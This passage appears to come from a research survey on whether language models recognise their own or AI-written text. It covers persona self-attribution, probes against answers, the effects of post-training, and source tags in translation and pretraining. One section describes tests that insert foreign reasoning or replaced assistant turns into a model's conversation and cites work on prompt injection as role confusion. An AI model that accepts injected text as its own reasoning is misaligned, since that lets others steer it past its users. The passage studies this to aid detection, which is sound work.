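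Two measurements predicted the Assistant's claims. One was the distance between the average activations under a persona's instruction and under the Assistant's. The other was the *entropy gap*, the extra uncertainty of the Assistant on persona $p$'s text compared with $p$ itself:

$$\Delta H_p = H_{\text{Assistant}}(\text{text}_p) - H_p(\text{text}_p)$$

Across the 22 personas, the claim rate correlated at −0.88 with distance and −0.81 with the entropy gap. The Assistant tended to claim a text less often when it was much less certain about what came next than the persona that wrote it. But distance and the entropy gap correlated with each other at 0.66, and both may measure how unlike an assistant a persona sounds.

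The pattern did not hold when distinctive personas were the judges. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. Distance alone can't explain this asymmetry, because the distance between two personas is the same in both directions. For these judges, the best predictor was how much lower their entropy was than the Assistant's on the same text. The entropy of the persona that wrote the text was a poor predictor.

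G. tested whether the Assistant was special by using each of the other 22 personas as the point of comparison instead. For seven of the eight most distinctive judges, the Assistant was among the three best points of comparison out of the 23. A rule that used a judge's distance from the Assistant to choose between predictors reached a correlation of 0.47 with the claims of judges it hadn't been fitted to. The Assistant therefore tends to play a special role, but with many exceptions.

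G. interprets these results as an approximate likelihood-ratio test. To decide whether it wrote text $x$, persona $e$ would compare its own probability for the text with the Assistant's:

$$\ln q_e(x) - \ln q_{\text{Assistant}}(x)$$

For instance, if the pirate instruction makes each token of a 30-token summary 0.2 nats less surprising, the total difference is 6 nats, which multiplies the odds in favour of the pirate by about 400. On this account, the Assistant is the alternative because a persona's instruction moves the model away from its default state, which is the only other writer every persona can easily refer to.

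The likelihood-ratio account, which G. presents as speculative, explains least in the most important case, when the Assistant itself is the judge. The two terms are then identical, so their difference is always zero. G. looked for another point of comparison that the Assistant might use, including the base model, but didn't find one.

G. steered the model by shifting activations in the first 29 of its 80 layers along a direction linked to the entropy of upcoming predictions. At one extreme, the probability of "Me" was about 0.99 for both the model's own summaries and human ones, and at the other it was about 0.05 for both. Steering thus changed how likely the model was to claim a text as its own, but at both extremes the model could no longer tell its own summaries from human ones.

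Most of this effect came from tokens before the summary. When G. steered only the summary, the model stopped claiming its own text whichever way G. steered, and it never began to claim human text. This suggests that the direction doesn't measure how well the summary matches the model's writing, because steering one way should then have increased the model's claims. G. found that the direction mostly tracks a running average of uncertainty over the preceding context.

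These results also show that explicit recognition involves more than one process. The direction that changes answers about a quoted summary is related to entropy, but the model's verdict on a prefilled reply depended on information outside the surprise and entropy directions. When asked about a quoted summary, the model has no earlier request to compare the text with, so it may have to rely on other cues.

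It is unclear how far the Assistant's special role extends beyond these tests. The blog post *what would it mean if assistants are privileged* lists several ways a model might treat the Assistant differently from other personas, such as making more concentrated predictions. In informal tests where models continued a user's message, a Qwen model slipped into the style of its own reasoning, and a Gemma model either repeated one word or began to answer as the Assistant. The post concludes that evidence for such special treatment is still lacking.

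### "Mine" or "predictable to me"?

A model can judge whether it wrote a text only from the words and their context. That judgment can still involve more than how predictable the text is, meaning the probability the model itself assigns to it, because authorship also depends on how probable the text would be if someone else had written it.

G.'s results for the Assistant show where the two come apart:

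| Text | Written by the same network? | Probability of "Me" |
|---|---|---|
| Its own summaries at ordinary sampling settings | yes | 0.85–0.88 |
| Its own summaries with very random sampling | yes | falls sharply |
| Its summaries as a pirate | yes | 0.05 |
| Summaries by a base model | no | about as high as for its own |
| Summaries by people | no | near 0 |
| Famous passages | no | near 0 |

The strongest evidence against predictability alone comes from the famous passages, which the model predicts easily but doesn't attribute to itself. A simple likelihood ratio doesn't fully explain these results either. If every persona has memorised a passage, the ratio is close to one and gives no evidence either way, yet the model rates the Declaration of Independence as almost certainly not its own. This may be because it recognises the actual author. G. found that the model is good at identifying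 famous authors from short excerpts and seems to use some of the same features to recognise its own text.

The other rows make it hard to interpret "Me" as indicating which network produced the text. The model does not classify text it wrote as a pirate as its own, but it does classify a base model's text that way. It also classified off-policy summaries by a post-trained model as its own. These results fit poorly with G.'s statement that the model can very accurately distinguish its own text from other language models' text. The model seems to recognise text that the Assistant could have written, which is a broader category than text that it did write.

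The lower entropy on a model's own replies is tied even more closely to predictability, since the model's response to surprise can produce at least some of it. A stricter version of the five-model test would select other models' replies that the model reading them finds exactly as predictable as its own. Any remaining difference in entropy would have to come from something other than average surprise.

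The Llama results in *LLM Self-Recognition* showed that activations contain information that perplexity, a measure of average surprise, doesn't capture. The gap between the two was even larger for Ministral-3-8B. Without the prompt, perplexity had an AUC of only 0.32, because the human summaries were usually more predictable, yet a linear classifier on the activations reached 0.9999. With the prompt, perplexity alone reached at least 0.97 for every model tested. These tests compared model text only with human text, so the classifier may have detected assistant prose in general rather than the model's own writing.

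What a model treats as its own text may also change when its Assistant character changes. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) examines models that behave badly in many situations after developers fine-tune them on a narrow set of harmful examples. In all but one of the cases tested, this fine-tuning reduced self-recognition to nearly chance. This drop is plausible if the model treats text as its own when its Assistant character would write it, because the fine-tuning changed that character. However, the fine-tuning could also have damaged the model's ability to answer questions about authorship without changing what it treats as its own.

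## What models answer when asked who wrote a text

The simplest way to test whether a model can tell synthetic from human-written text is to ask it. Laubrock trained probes on a set of models and then asked the same models about the same texts, to find out whether models answer wrongly because they lack the information or because they fail to use it when answering. The probes distinguished the texts well, but the models' answers were mostly close to chance, and some were systematically wrong.

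### Probes and answers compared

The study covers six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters: Google's Gemma 3 in two sizes, Alibaba's Qwen3, the Swiss model Apertus 1.5, and OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. Each has a post-trained version. For Apertus and the OLMo models, the developers also released the intermediate versions from each stage of post-training.

Besides the textbook summaries, Laubrock used two German corpora that the models are unlikely to have seen in training. The first contains short messages that psychology students wrote on current topics, and messages on the same topics that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote as if for a private group chat. Laubrock cut every message to its first 25 words. The second pairs a journalist's articles for a local newspaper with articles that GPT-5.4 wrote from the same facts. All three corpora are private because of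 consent, confidentiality or copyright, so other researchers can't rerun the authorship tests.

The probes used activations at the last token of the prompt, which is where the model produces its answer, two-thirds of the way through the network. The table gives d′ for the probes and for the answers to the same plain prompt:

| | Chats | News | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes (median) | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
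| Word-frequency classifier | 1.73 | near maximum | near maximum |
| Answers of the six base models | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −0.12 to 1.64 |
| Answers of the six post-trained models | −0.81 to 0.28 | −1.01 to 0.07 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The highest d′ Laubrock could measure with this many texts was 3.14 for the news and 3.73 for the textbooks, so the textbook probes were almost perfect. In a separate experiment, people had an AUC of 0.82 on the chats, or a d′ of about 1.3, close to the probes' result.

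The word-frequency classifier did at least as well as the probes. Even a probe on the average of the tokens' input vectors, before any layer had processed them, reached 1.48 on the chats. The information the probes found is therefore mostly ordinary vocabulary and style, and their success is not evidence of a deeper representation of authorship. But this information was available at the position where the model forms its answer, and the answers reflected little of it.

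A user would see even less discrimination than the table suggests. In 23 of the 36 combinations of model and corpus, the model gave the same one-word answer to more than 95% of the texts. The OLMo 2 base model called 89% of the chats AI when the question listed the two options in one order, and none of the chats AI when the order was reversed. The d′ values describe the log-probabilities behind these answers, averaged over both orders.

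### Why a negative d′ is not a bias

A model that is reluctant to say "AI" will give many wrong answers, but reluctance alone can't push d′ below zero. Suppose a bias subtracts the same amount $b$ from every text's score. For a synthetic text with score $s_M$ and a human-written one with score $s_H$, the difference is

$$(s_M - b) - (s_H - b) = s_M - s_H$$

The bias cancels, so the same text still has the higher score. To do consistently worse than guessing, a model has to respond to real differences between the texts and treat them as signs of the wrong author. The post-trained Qwen3 had a d′ of −1.01 on the news, equivalent to an AUC of 0.24. Reversing its scores would give a detector with an AUC of 0.76.

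Single values can still fall below zero by chance, especially for the news, which comes from only 14 articles. The reversal on the chats is less likely to be due to chance, because it appeared in the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with all three question wordings Laubrock tried.

Laubrock also manipulated the bias by telling the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study were synthetic. A higher stated share made the models more likely to answer "AI" wherever their answers could change. Sensitivity (d′) changed by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, so bias and sensitivity behaved as roughly separate quantities.

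A Bayesian reader whose prior rises from 20% to 80% adds ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8), or 2.77 nats, to the log-odds of every text. The base models' scores moved by 0.18 to 1.40 nats. After post-training, five of the six moved by more than the Bayesian amount, 3.67 to 10.93 nats, partly because post-trained models give more extreme scores in general. The shift also depended on wording. For the smaller Gemma model, it fell from 10.65 to 5.61 nats when the sentence named the human share first.

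### Which cues the answers follow

Laubrock's probes show how a reader could score below chance. Probes trained on the news and applied to the chats ranked the texts the wrong way round, with a median d′ of −0.46 in the Gemma models and similar values in Qwen3. Probes trained on the chats and applied to the news did a little better than chance, with d′ from 0.37 to 0.87. Some properties that mark synthetic text in one genre mark human-written text in another, which counts against a single authorship direction.

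Probe scores are hard to compare with the models' answers, because a probe learns from labelled examples which features indicate AI authorship in each corpus, whereas a model that is simply asked has to rely on what it already associates with AI writing. Classifiers trained on other data are a fairer comparison for the answers on the chats, and they did badly too. EditLens, a detector that other researchers had trained on English texts, had an AUC of 0.99 on the textbooks but only 0.57 on the chats. The models' failure to use the information in an unfamiliar genre is therefore less surprising than the high probe scores make it seem.

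To find out what the models associate with AI writing, Laubrock measured 34 properties of each chat message and compared how they relate to the true author and to the models' answers. Most of the post-trained models tended to attribute messages to AI when they had long words, more nouns and adjectives, and low readability. The opposite was closer to the truth in this corpus, where the students used more adjectives and long words, and the synthetic messages used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary.

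The models may be relying on an outdated stereotype of AI writing. Earlier chatbots wrote formally and impersonally, and many texts describe them that way, but a current model imitating a group chat doesn't fit that description. The analysis is correlational, so it can't confirm this explanation. The results do fit poorly with another explanation, that models take their own familiar register for human writing, because then they should have judged formal text to be human.

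### What post-training changes

Laubrock gave each base model and its post-trained version the same plain prompt to isolate the effect of post-training. Sensitivity (d′) was lower in the post-trained version in 14 of 18 comparisons. Averaged by model family, the drop was 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.56. The largest drop was in the bigger Gemma model on the textbook summaries, where d′ fell from 1.64 to 0.68, lowering the AUC from about 0.88 to 0.68.

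Post-training made these models worse at judging authorship on average, but the effect varied a lot and was not reliable in individual cases. All six families got worse, though OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 only slightly. The mean drop over three wordings of the prompt was 0.29, but only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and corpus declined under all three.

Where the developers released intermediate versions, most of the change appeared at the first stage, supervised fine-tuning. On the textbooks, OLMo 2's score fell from −0.12 to −0.50 at that stage and stayed there through preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Apertus's score fell from 0.43 to −0.04 and also stayed there. The conversational version of OLMo 3 was an exception, because its answers on the chats got worse only when it was trained on preferences.

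This seems to conflict with Ackerman and Panickssery's finding that post-training gave a Llama model some ability to recognise its own text. But the tasks differ. Their model had to pick out ordinary assistant prose, which post-training data is full of. Learning to imitate an assistant doesn't teach a model that a chatty message about the news might come from an AI.

If the models failed only because they associated the wrong features with AI writing, a few labelled examples might correct this. With 16 examples in the prompt, d′ rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests on the chats and 4 of 6 on the textbooks. Two examples hardly helped. Even with 16, the gap between base and post-trained models remained. On the chats, d′ rose from −0.21 to 0.48 for the smaller Gemma base model, but only from −0.72 to −0.27 for its post-trained version. Wrong associations that examples can correct therefore explain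 part of the failure, but not the part that post-training added.

### Where the change sits in the network

A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same architecture and start from the same weights, so it is possible to run the lower layers of one under the upper layers of the other. Laubrock did this with base and supervised fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, a technique known as *model stitching*. These are the results for the 32 layers of Apertus on the textbook summaries:

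| First 8 layers | Other 24 layers | d′ of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| base | base | 0.43 |
| fine-tuned | fine-tuned | −0.04 |
| base | fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| fine-tuned | base | −0.50 |

The outcome depended on the first eight layers. In OLMo 2, six fine-tuned layers at the bottom were enough to produce the whole decline. This suggests that fine-tuning did more than change how the model words its final answer, since the upper layers should have decided the outcome if that were the only change.

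The table also shows a problem with the method, because both hybrids score outside the range of the two models they were made from. With one fine-tuned layer under 31 base layers, d′ was 0.73, better than either parent. Hybrids stayed close to the parents' range on a control task about facts, but the models were good at that task, and small disturbances matter more when a model is barely above chance. Stitching shows that the early weights can carry the difference into another network, but it is weaker evidence that those weights compute the difference.

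Patching shows more precisely where in the prompt the change acts. Here, Laubrock replaced activations in each version of the model with those from the other version reading the same prompt. At layer 16, halfway through the network, exchanging the activations of the text itself made almost no difference. The Apertus base model stayed at 0.43, and the fine-tuned one went from −0.04 to −0.11. Exchanging the activations after the text, at the question and the answer cue, had a much larger effect. The fine-tuned model rose to 0.41 with the base model's activations, and the base model fell to −0.42 with the fine-tuned model's.

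In the lower half of Apertus, the text's own activations carried between about a fifth and two-thirds of the difference, depending on the layer. In OLMo 2, they carried none at any layer. By the middle of the network, the difference between the two versions therefore lies in the information that later positions have received from the text. The patch can't isolate the computation that caused this, because the activations at layer 16 contain everything those positions have accumulated in the layers below.

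The probe results are consistent with this. A probe trained on a base model's activations over the text worked almost as well on the post-trained version, where d′ fell by at most 0.15 on average. At the last token, the drop was larger, between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper layers. However, many of the text probes scored so close to the maximum that a decline might not show. Only the chats provide a real test, and there the drop was still at most 0.16.

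### When fine-tuning helps

Post-training can also improve the readout. Laubrock repeated the analysis with public statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and asked the models whether they were true. Probes could decode the truth of every statement in all six base models. But the Apertus base model's answers had a d′ of −0.88, apparently because it responded to whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, the model ranked every pair of statements correctly.

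The difference may come from the training data. The fine-tuning collection for OLMo 2 has 939,344 conversations, and a keyword search found 2,685 that ask whether something is true or false. The search found no requests to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text, either in that collection or in a large sample of the Apertus collection. Because a keyword search can miss examples and a correlation across two collections is weak evidence, Laubrock ran a training experiment.

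In the experiment, the OLMo 2 base model was fine-tuned on 20,000 of its original conversations, with or without about 2,000 added questions about German news articles. The human articles came from the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, and Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models wrote the synthetic ones. In one version the added questions had correct authorship labels. In others the labels were random, or called the more formal articles AI regardless of who wrote them, or the question was about the article's topic instead. These are the resulting sensitivities:

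| Added questions | New articles from the same sources | Local newspaper | Textbooks | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Authorship, correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Authorship, labels by formality | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Authorship, random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Topic | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

After training on two thousand correct labels, a model that could only guess became a good detector. It worked even on text from models that hadn't written any of its training examples, namely GPT-5.4, which wrote the synthetic newspaper articles, and ChatGPT, which wrote the textbook summaries. But the same training made its answers about the chats worse than chance. A probe could still decode who wrote the chats from this model's activations, with a d′ of 1.32.

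Laubrock took a probe for synthetic news from the base model, before any fine-tuning, and scored each chat message with it. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the model trained on correct labels, compared with 0.04 for the model trained on random labels. Classifiers based on words or short character sequences from the same news articles correlated less strongly with the correctly trained model's answers, at 0.32 and 0.43, and added little beyond the probe's score. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have connected the answer to information that the base model already represented, which led to wrong answers on chats, where the same information indicates the opposite.

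The experiment shows that training data can set the direction of the readout. The cause of the decline in the published models remains unknown, because fine-tuning without the added questions didn't reproduce it. That fine-tuning run used only 2% of the original conversations and trained a small set of extra weights instead of the whole network.

### Larger models and longer texts

Laubrock notes that answers below chance might be rarer in larger models. A pilot with four commercial models on the same chat messages gives a mixed picture. The researcher tried five prompts and also asked for a confidence rating:

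| Model | AUC of confidence ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.20–0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53–0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.63–0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.69–0.90 |

About four in five messages were synthetic, but no model labelled more than 16% of the synthetic ones as AI with any prompt. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which generated those messages, labelled at most 7% and 14% of their own as AI, respectively. Opus's low rate mainly reflects a bias towards answering "human". With the best prompt, its confidence ratings separated synthetic from human messages better than the typical probe on the small models did. The smallest model's ratings tended to rank human messages as more likely to be AI than synthetic ones.

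The newest models do far better on longer texts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave 72 models one document at a time, with no examples or tools, and asked who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. In some documents a model had rewritten a person's text, and in others a person had written up a model's ideas. Always answering "human" to the question about the prose would give 50% accuracy. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 55% on that question, GPT-5.2 scored 75% a year later, and Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 94%.

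Models now almost never mistake human writing for AI writing. Gemini 4 Carbon did so for one of 9,687 English texts. Most of the remaining errors are in text that a model rewrote or polished for a person. Fable 5.2 is right about 81% of these texts, though some of them had only a few words changed. Open-weight models still trail, with Kimi K3.1 Pro scoring 83% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 71%.

Several differences could explain the contrast with the small models. Desai and colleagues' documents average 751 words, thirty times the length of the chats, and each additional token provides more evidence about the author. Their prompt also asked for observations and reasoning before the verdict, whereas Laubrock measured the probability of a one-word answer. The chats were also designed to sound like students. The models' general ability matters too, since accuracy correlated at 0.94 with an index of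 overall capability.

Newer models have also been trained on more chatbot text and more discussion of it, which seems to affect how well they can name a text's source. Claude Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts from 24 models released in 2026. It still named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, even though two of those models were released after it. For texts by the other eight companies' models, it named the right company only 20% of the time.

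Desai and colleagues found that the three best judges attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3 to Claude. They suggest that Kimi's developer, Moonshot, may have trained it on Claude's output, as Anthropic has alleged. If so, the judges correctly recognized Claude's style in texts that another model wrote. The Llama model in the self-recognition experiments made a similar mistake when it claimed to have written texts that only sounded like its Assistant.

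It is less clear how the frontier models reach their verdicts. The reasons they give resemble published findings about AI prose, such as its hedged assertions, but may not be the real ones. In 9.5% of its explanations for texts by people, Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that it predated language models. Yet when Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, the model reversed no more verdicts than when they reran the prompt unchanged. Nobody outside the companies that develop these models can train probes on them, so it is unknown whether their activations contain information that their answers do not reflect.

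### Recognising one's own code

Whether a model wrote a text itself is a narrower question, and yes-or-no accuracy can be a badly misleading measure of how well models answer it. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) had five models solve Python problems, then asked each whether it had written a given solution. A third of the solutions each model was asked about were its own. The models were GPT-5 and four smaller or older ones: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 Fast and DeepSeek-V3.

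GPT-5 never said it had written the code it was shown in 1,668 trials, and sometimes replied that it had no way of knowing. Claude Haiku claimed at most 6% of the solutions on any set of problems, while Grok and Gemini claimed between 58% and 97%. A model that always says no is right two-thirds of the time, so plain accuracy mostly favors models that rarely say yes. Barkhordar and Thapa therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of how often a model accepts its own code and how often it rejects others'. It was between 49% and 58% in all 15 combinations of model and problem set. Grok had the best result, claiming 89% of its own solutions but also 72% of the others.

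When shown two solutions side by side, most of the models claimed the longer, better documented one, so their accuracy depended largely on whether they wrote longer code than their opponent. GPT-5 picked its own solution over Grok's 82% of the time, and Claude Haiku picked its own over DeepSeek's 84% of the time. But Claude Haiku was right only 32% of the time against GPT-5, and DeepSeek was right about 30% of the time against every opponent. Across 14 pairings, accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with how often a model's own solution was the longer one.

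To test this, Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments, documentation and type annotations and gave the variables neutral names. The code still passed the same tests. GPT-5's accuracy against Grok fell from 82% to 45%, but a simple classifier trained on the stripped code could still tell the two apart 94% of the time, so the code still contained information that the models' answers didn't reflect. But as with the German texts, the classifier had labelled examples and the models had none.

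Some answers here are also below chance, and they look a lot like stereotypes. Given pairs of solutions by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.3-Codex correctly identified Claude's only 8% of the time. Claude Haiku documents nearly all its functions, so it is reasonable to associate Claude with documentation, but Opus had documented only 7 of its 257 solutions. GPT-5.3-Codex evidently distinguished the two styles but matched them to the wrong names. The experiment can't rule out that it instead attributed the more polished code to the model it considered stronger.

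Barkhordar and Thapa also report that in their first attempt at this task, the prompt mistakenly listed the two authors in the same order as their solutions, and most judges scored 86 to 99% just by following that order.

### Noticing a replaced turn

Wang and colleagues tested whether models can detect a substituted assistant turn in a conversation. They took conversations from two public datasets, replaced an assistant turn in some of them with text from another source, and asked 14 models how likely it was that someone had tampered with the turn. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUC of 0.80.

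This tests whether models notice that a turn doesn't belong in its conversation more than it tests whether they recognize their own writing. The original turns came from the datasets, so the model being tested hadn't written those either. Almost none of the models commented on a replaced turn when they were only asked to continue the conversation. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues asked models to choose between harmless options, such as indie and blockbuster games, and inserted reasoning in favour of the option the model normally rejects. Opus 4.5 said that the inserted text wasn't its own in about 35% of cases, and it never disowned text it had written. With a prompt that gave it more help, it identified 95% of the insertions. A low detection rate may therefore depend as much on how the model is asked as on what it can recognise.

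Style was a major cue. When a different model had rephrased the inserted reasoning, the Claude models were much more likely to deny having written it. Probes in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) showed that style can even outweigh role tags, the markers that separate the turns, in how a model internally assigns text to a speaker.

Models' answers also depend on cues that have little to do with authorship. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a long record of programming work as their own if the task had succeeded. Opus 4.6 denied authorship of nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Opus 4.5 was good at recognising its own programming records but close to chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern.

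Part of the apparent skill at attribution came from the testing software, which inserted hidden formatting tags into GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded saved conversations. Opus 4.5's responses included the tags as a reason for its attribution, and its attributions changed substantially after Wang and colleagues removed the tags.

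## Training experiments that label the source of text

In Laubrock's fine-tuning experiment, a model learned to judge authorship from correct answers in its training data. Developers can also put a source tag before a training document, so that the model reads the source before the text. The first method requires the model to infer the source from the text, but a tag given in advance makes that unnecessary. Experiments with source tags therefore mainly measure how much a model gains from being told the source. A large gain suggests that the model was not separating the sources well without the tags.

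### Tagging synthetic sentences in machine translation

Several years before ChatGPT, machine translation researchers ran training experiments that labeled the source of text. A system that translates English into German learns from pairs of sentences that people have translated. These pairs are scarce, but German text on its own is plentiful. In *back-translation*, developers train another system to translate German into English, use it to translate German sentences, and add the resulting pairs to the training data. In each added pair, the German is human-written and the English is synthetic, although it comes from a translation system rather than a general language model.

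Earlier work found that back-translation helps more if developers damage the synthetic English by deleting some words, blanking out others and shuffling the rest slightly. "Raise the child, love the child" might become "Raise child love child, the". The usual explanation was that the damage made the training data more varied. In *Tagged Back-Translation*, Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019) suspected instead that the damage helped by showing the system which sentences were synthetic. They left the sentences intact and put a reserved token in front of each synthetic one.

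The table shows BLEU scores for translation from English. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much a system's output overlaps with a human translation.

| Training data | German | Romanian | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-translated pairs only | 32.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| With back-translations | 33.1 | 32.6 | 29.2 |
| With damaged back-translations | 34.7 | 32.0 | 33.8 |
| With tagged back-translations | 34.8 | 33.0 | 34.1 |

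Tagging the synthetic sentences worked at least as well as damaging them in all three languages. For French, the same synthetic sentences lowered the system's score by 3.6 points without a tag and raised it by 1.3 points with one. The exact size of these changes is uncertain because Caswell and colleagues ran each French set-up only once and suspected they had not tuned it well.

A control experiment with German supports their explanation. When they damaged the English in the human-translated pairs as well, the damage no longer distinguished the two sources, and the score fell to 32.1. Adding the tag to the synthetic sentences then raised it to 33.5.

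The damage to the sentences had therefore acted as an implicit label. The system learned to treat scrambled sentences separately, even though the training data did not explicitly mark them as synthetic. Ordinary back-translations also differ from human-written English, but apparently not enough for the system to distinguish them without a label.

The trained system used the tag. On average, it gave the tag 5.3 times as much attention as an even spread over the sentence would have. When Caswell and colleagues put the tag on human-written test sentences, the score fell by 2.9 points. The output also became more like the synthetic training pairs. The share of output words that also appeared in the English sentence rose from 8.9% to 10.7%, close to the 11.4% in the back-translated data.

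Separate tags for the year of each news article gave no benefit beyond that of the general tag. Tags also did not help with *forward translation*, in which a person wrote the input sentence and a machine produced the translation that the system learns to imitate.

### Original text and translationese

Some English sentences in standard test sets are human translations from the other language. Such text, known as *translationese*, tends to be simpler and more uniform than original writing, as do machine translations. *Tagged Back-translation Revisited* (Marie, Rubino and Fujita, 2020) scored original and translated test sentences separately to find out what goes wrong when back-translated training text is not tagged.

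They trained German and French systems with 25 million back-translated sentences. Without tags, the synthetic data lowered the score on every set of original sentences but usually raised it on translationese. The largest drop was on original English sentences from the 2014 French test, where the score fell from 38.2 to 26.1. With tags, the score was 39.7.

The untagged systems were applying what they had learned from synthetic input to human-written input. An ideal reader in the mixture argument would avoid this mistake by inferring the source and adjusting, but that reader already knows what each source is like and has a whole document to judge from. A translation system has to learn what the sources are like during training, often from one sentence at a time, so a tag can help it much more than it would help the ideal reader.

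Marie and colleagues also tagged the test sentences. Tagging lowered the score on original text by 2.0 to 11.1 points and raised it on translationese in six of eight tests, by up to 3.6 points. The tag had appeared only on machine translations in training, but it also helped with human translations, so the system had associated it with something broader than the output of one machine.

The tag mattered less for systems trained on only 200,000 human-translated pairs. Back-translation improved these systems with or without the tag. Marie and colleagues call the tag's effect on them negligible, although the changes in their scores on original text ranged from −1.2 to +2.8 points.

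BLEU probably exaggerates the harm from untagged data. When the test sentence is original English, the French reference is a translation, so a system that writes more natural French can score lower. According to *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (2020), professional translators found that back-translation improved translations of both original text and translationese.

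*Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (Riley, Caswell and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated the problem with BLEU by using tags to control a system's output. The researchers wanted to translate original English into French that reads as if a French speaker had written it. No training pair is an example of this, because at least one side of every pair is a translation. They therefore trained a classifier to recognise original French, tagged the pairs whose French side it judged original, and chose at test time whether to supply the tag.

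| System and requested output | BLEU | Adequacy (six-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without tags | 43.9 | 4.51 |
| Trained with tags, translationese requested | 44.6 | 4.67 |
| Trained with tags, original French requested | 41.5 | 4.72 |

People preferred the output with the lowest BLEU score. Native French speakers judged it more fluent than the translationese output in 30.7% of comparisons and less fluent in 24.2%, though they often disagreed with one another. The difference in adequacy between the two tagged outputs was too small to be reliable. With German, tagging did not improve BLEU, even when the requested style matched the test sentences.

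The classifier was trained on machine translations, because labelled human translations are rare. It had an F1 score of 0.81 on human-translated French when its synthetic examples were English news articles translated into French. When Riley and colleagues instead made the synthetic examples by translating French articles into English and back, so that the topics matched, F1 fell to 0.68. The first classifier had probably relied partly on the topics that English newspapers cover. Even so, the classifier's labels were accurate enough for the translation system to learn two styles of French.

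### Predicting the source without a tag

The systems described so far could read the source from a tag. In *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*, Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019) instead trained a French–English system to predict the tag. Each training pair consisted of a human-written text and its machine translation. The original was French in some pairs and English in others, so the French input was sometimes human-written and sometimes synthetic. The input carried no label, but the system had to begin each translation by naming the original language.

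It named the right language for 83% of the training sentences. The test sentences were either original French or French that people had translated from English, with no machine translation. It was right on 69% of those, which Bogoychev and Sennrich describe as far above chance.

The 69% is an average of two very different results. The system called 89.4% of the original French sentences French, but it also called 51% of the human translations French, so it was right about only half of the translations. Because it was strongly biased towards answering "French", the gap between the two rates measures its sensitivity better than the average does. That gap corresponds to a d′ of about 1.2, or an AUC of 0.81.

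Since no machine had produced the test sentences, the system can't have been relying only on machine errors. It may have detected translationese, topics or both. Topics could help because French newspapers cover subjects such as elections in Quebec, while the English ones in this collection mostly cover American and international news. Bogoychev and Sennrich could not separate the two effects, but their other tests suggest that both contribute.

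This result, like a probe's success, does not show whether the network would have identified the text's source if its training had not rewarded the right answer.

### Source labels in pretraining

When a language model trains on a mixture of good and bad sources, a label can change which facts it retains. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models on invented biographies. One-eighth of the training tokens described a limited group of people, and each fact about them appeared 100 times. The other seven-eighths described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared and hardly any of whom appeared twice.

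These one-off biographies were useless to the model, and they interfered with its learning of the others. It stored about 20 times less information about the useful biographies than when trained on them alone. When Allen-Zhu and Li put one special token in front of every useful biography, the reduction shrank to a factor of two, and with 300 repetitions instead of 100, it disappeared. Tagging the useless biographies instead also worked. The training setup did not specify which group was worth learning, so the model must have learned that facts after the token tend to recur.

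This is close to the best case for a source label, because both groups of biographies used the same sentence templates and a reader could tell them apart only by knowing the names. Chatbot prose already contains many cues to its origin, so a label would add less. The harm also depended on the useless facts never recurring. When Allen-Zhu and Li filled the same seven-eighths with endless variations on the biographies of 1,000 people, the model learned the useful facts as well as before. Synthetic articles that repeat widely known facts may be closer to this harmless case.

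*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tested source labels on real web text. For the first 90% of training, each document began with its web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org. The model was trained to predict the text given the domain, but not the domain itself. The last 10% of training, called the *cooldown*, used documents without labels so that the model would also work without them.

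Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. Its average score on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning matched that of a standard model trained on 240 billion tokens, which is a saving of a third. They then varied the label, always testing the model without one:

| Label during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Web domain | 56.7 |
| A random string for each domain | 56.7 |
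| A short topic written by a language model | 56.6 |
| Only the domain's ending, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Web domain, without a cooldown | 50.3 |

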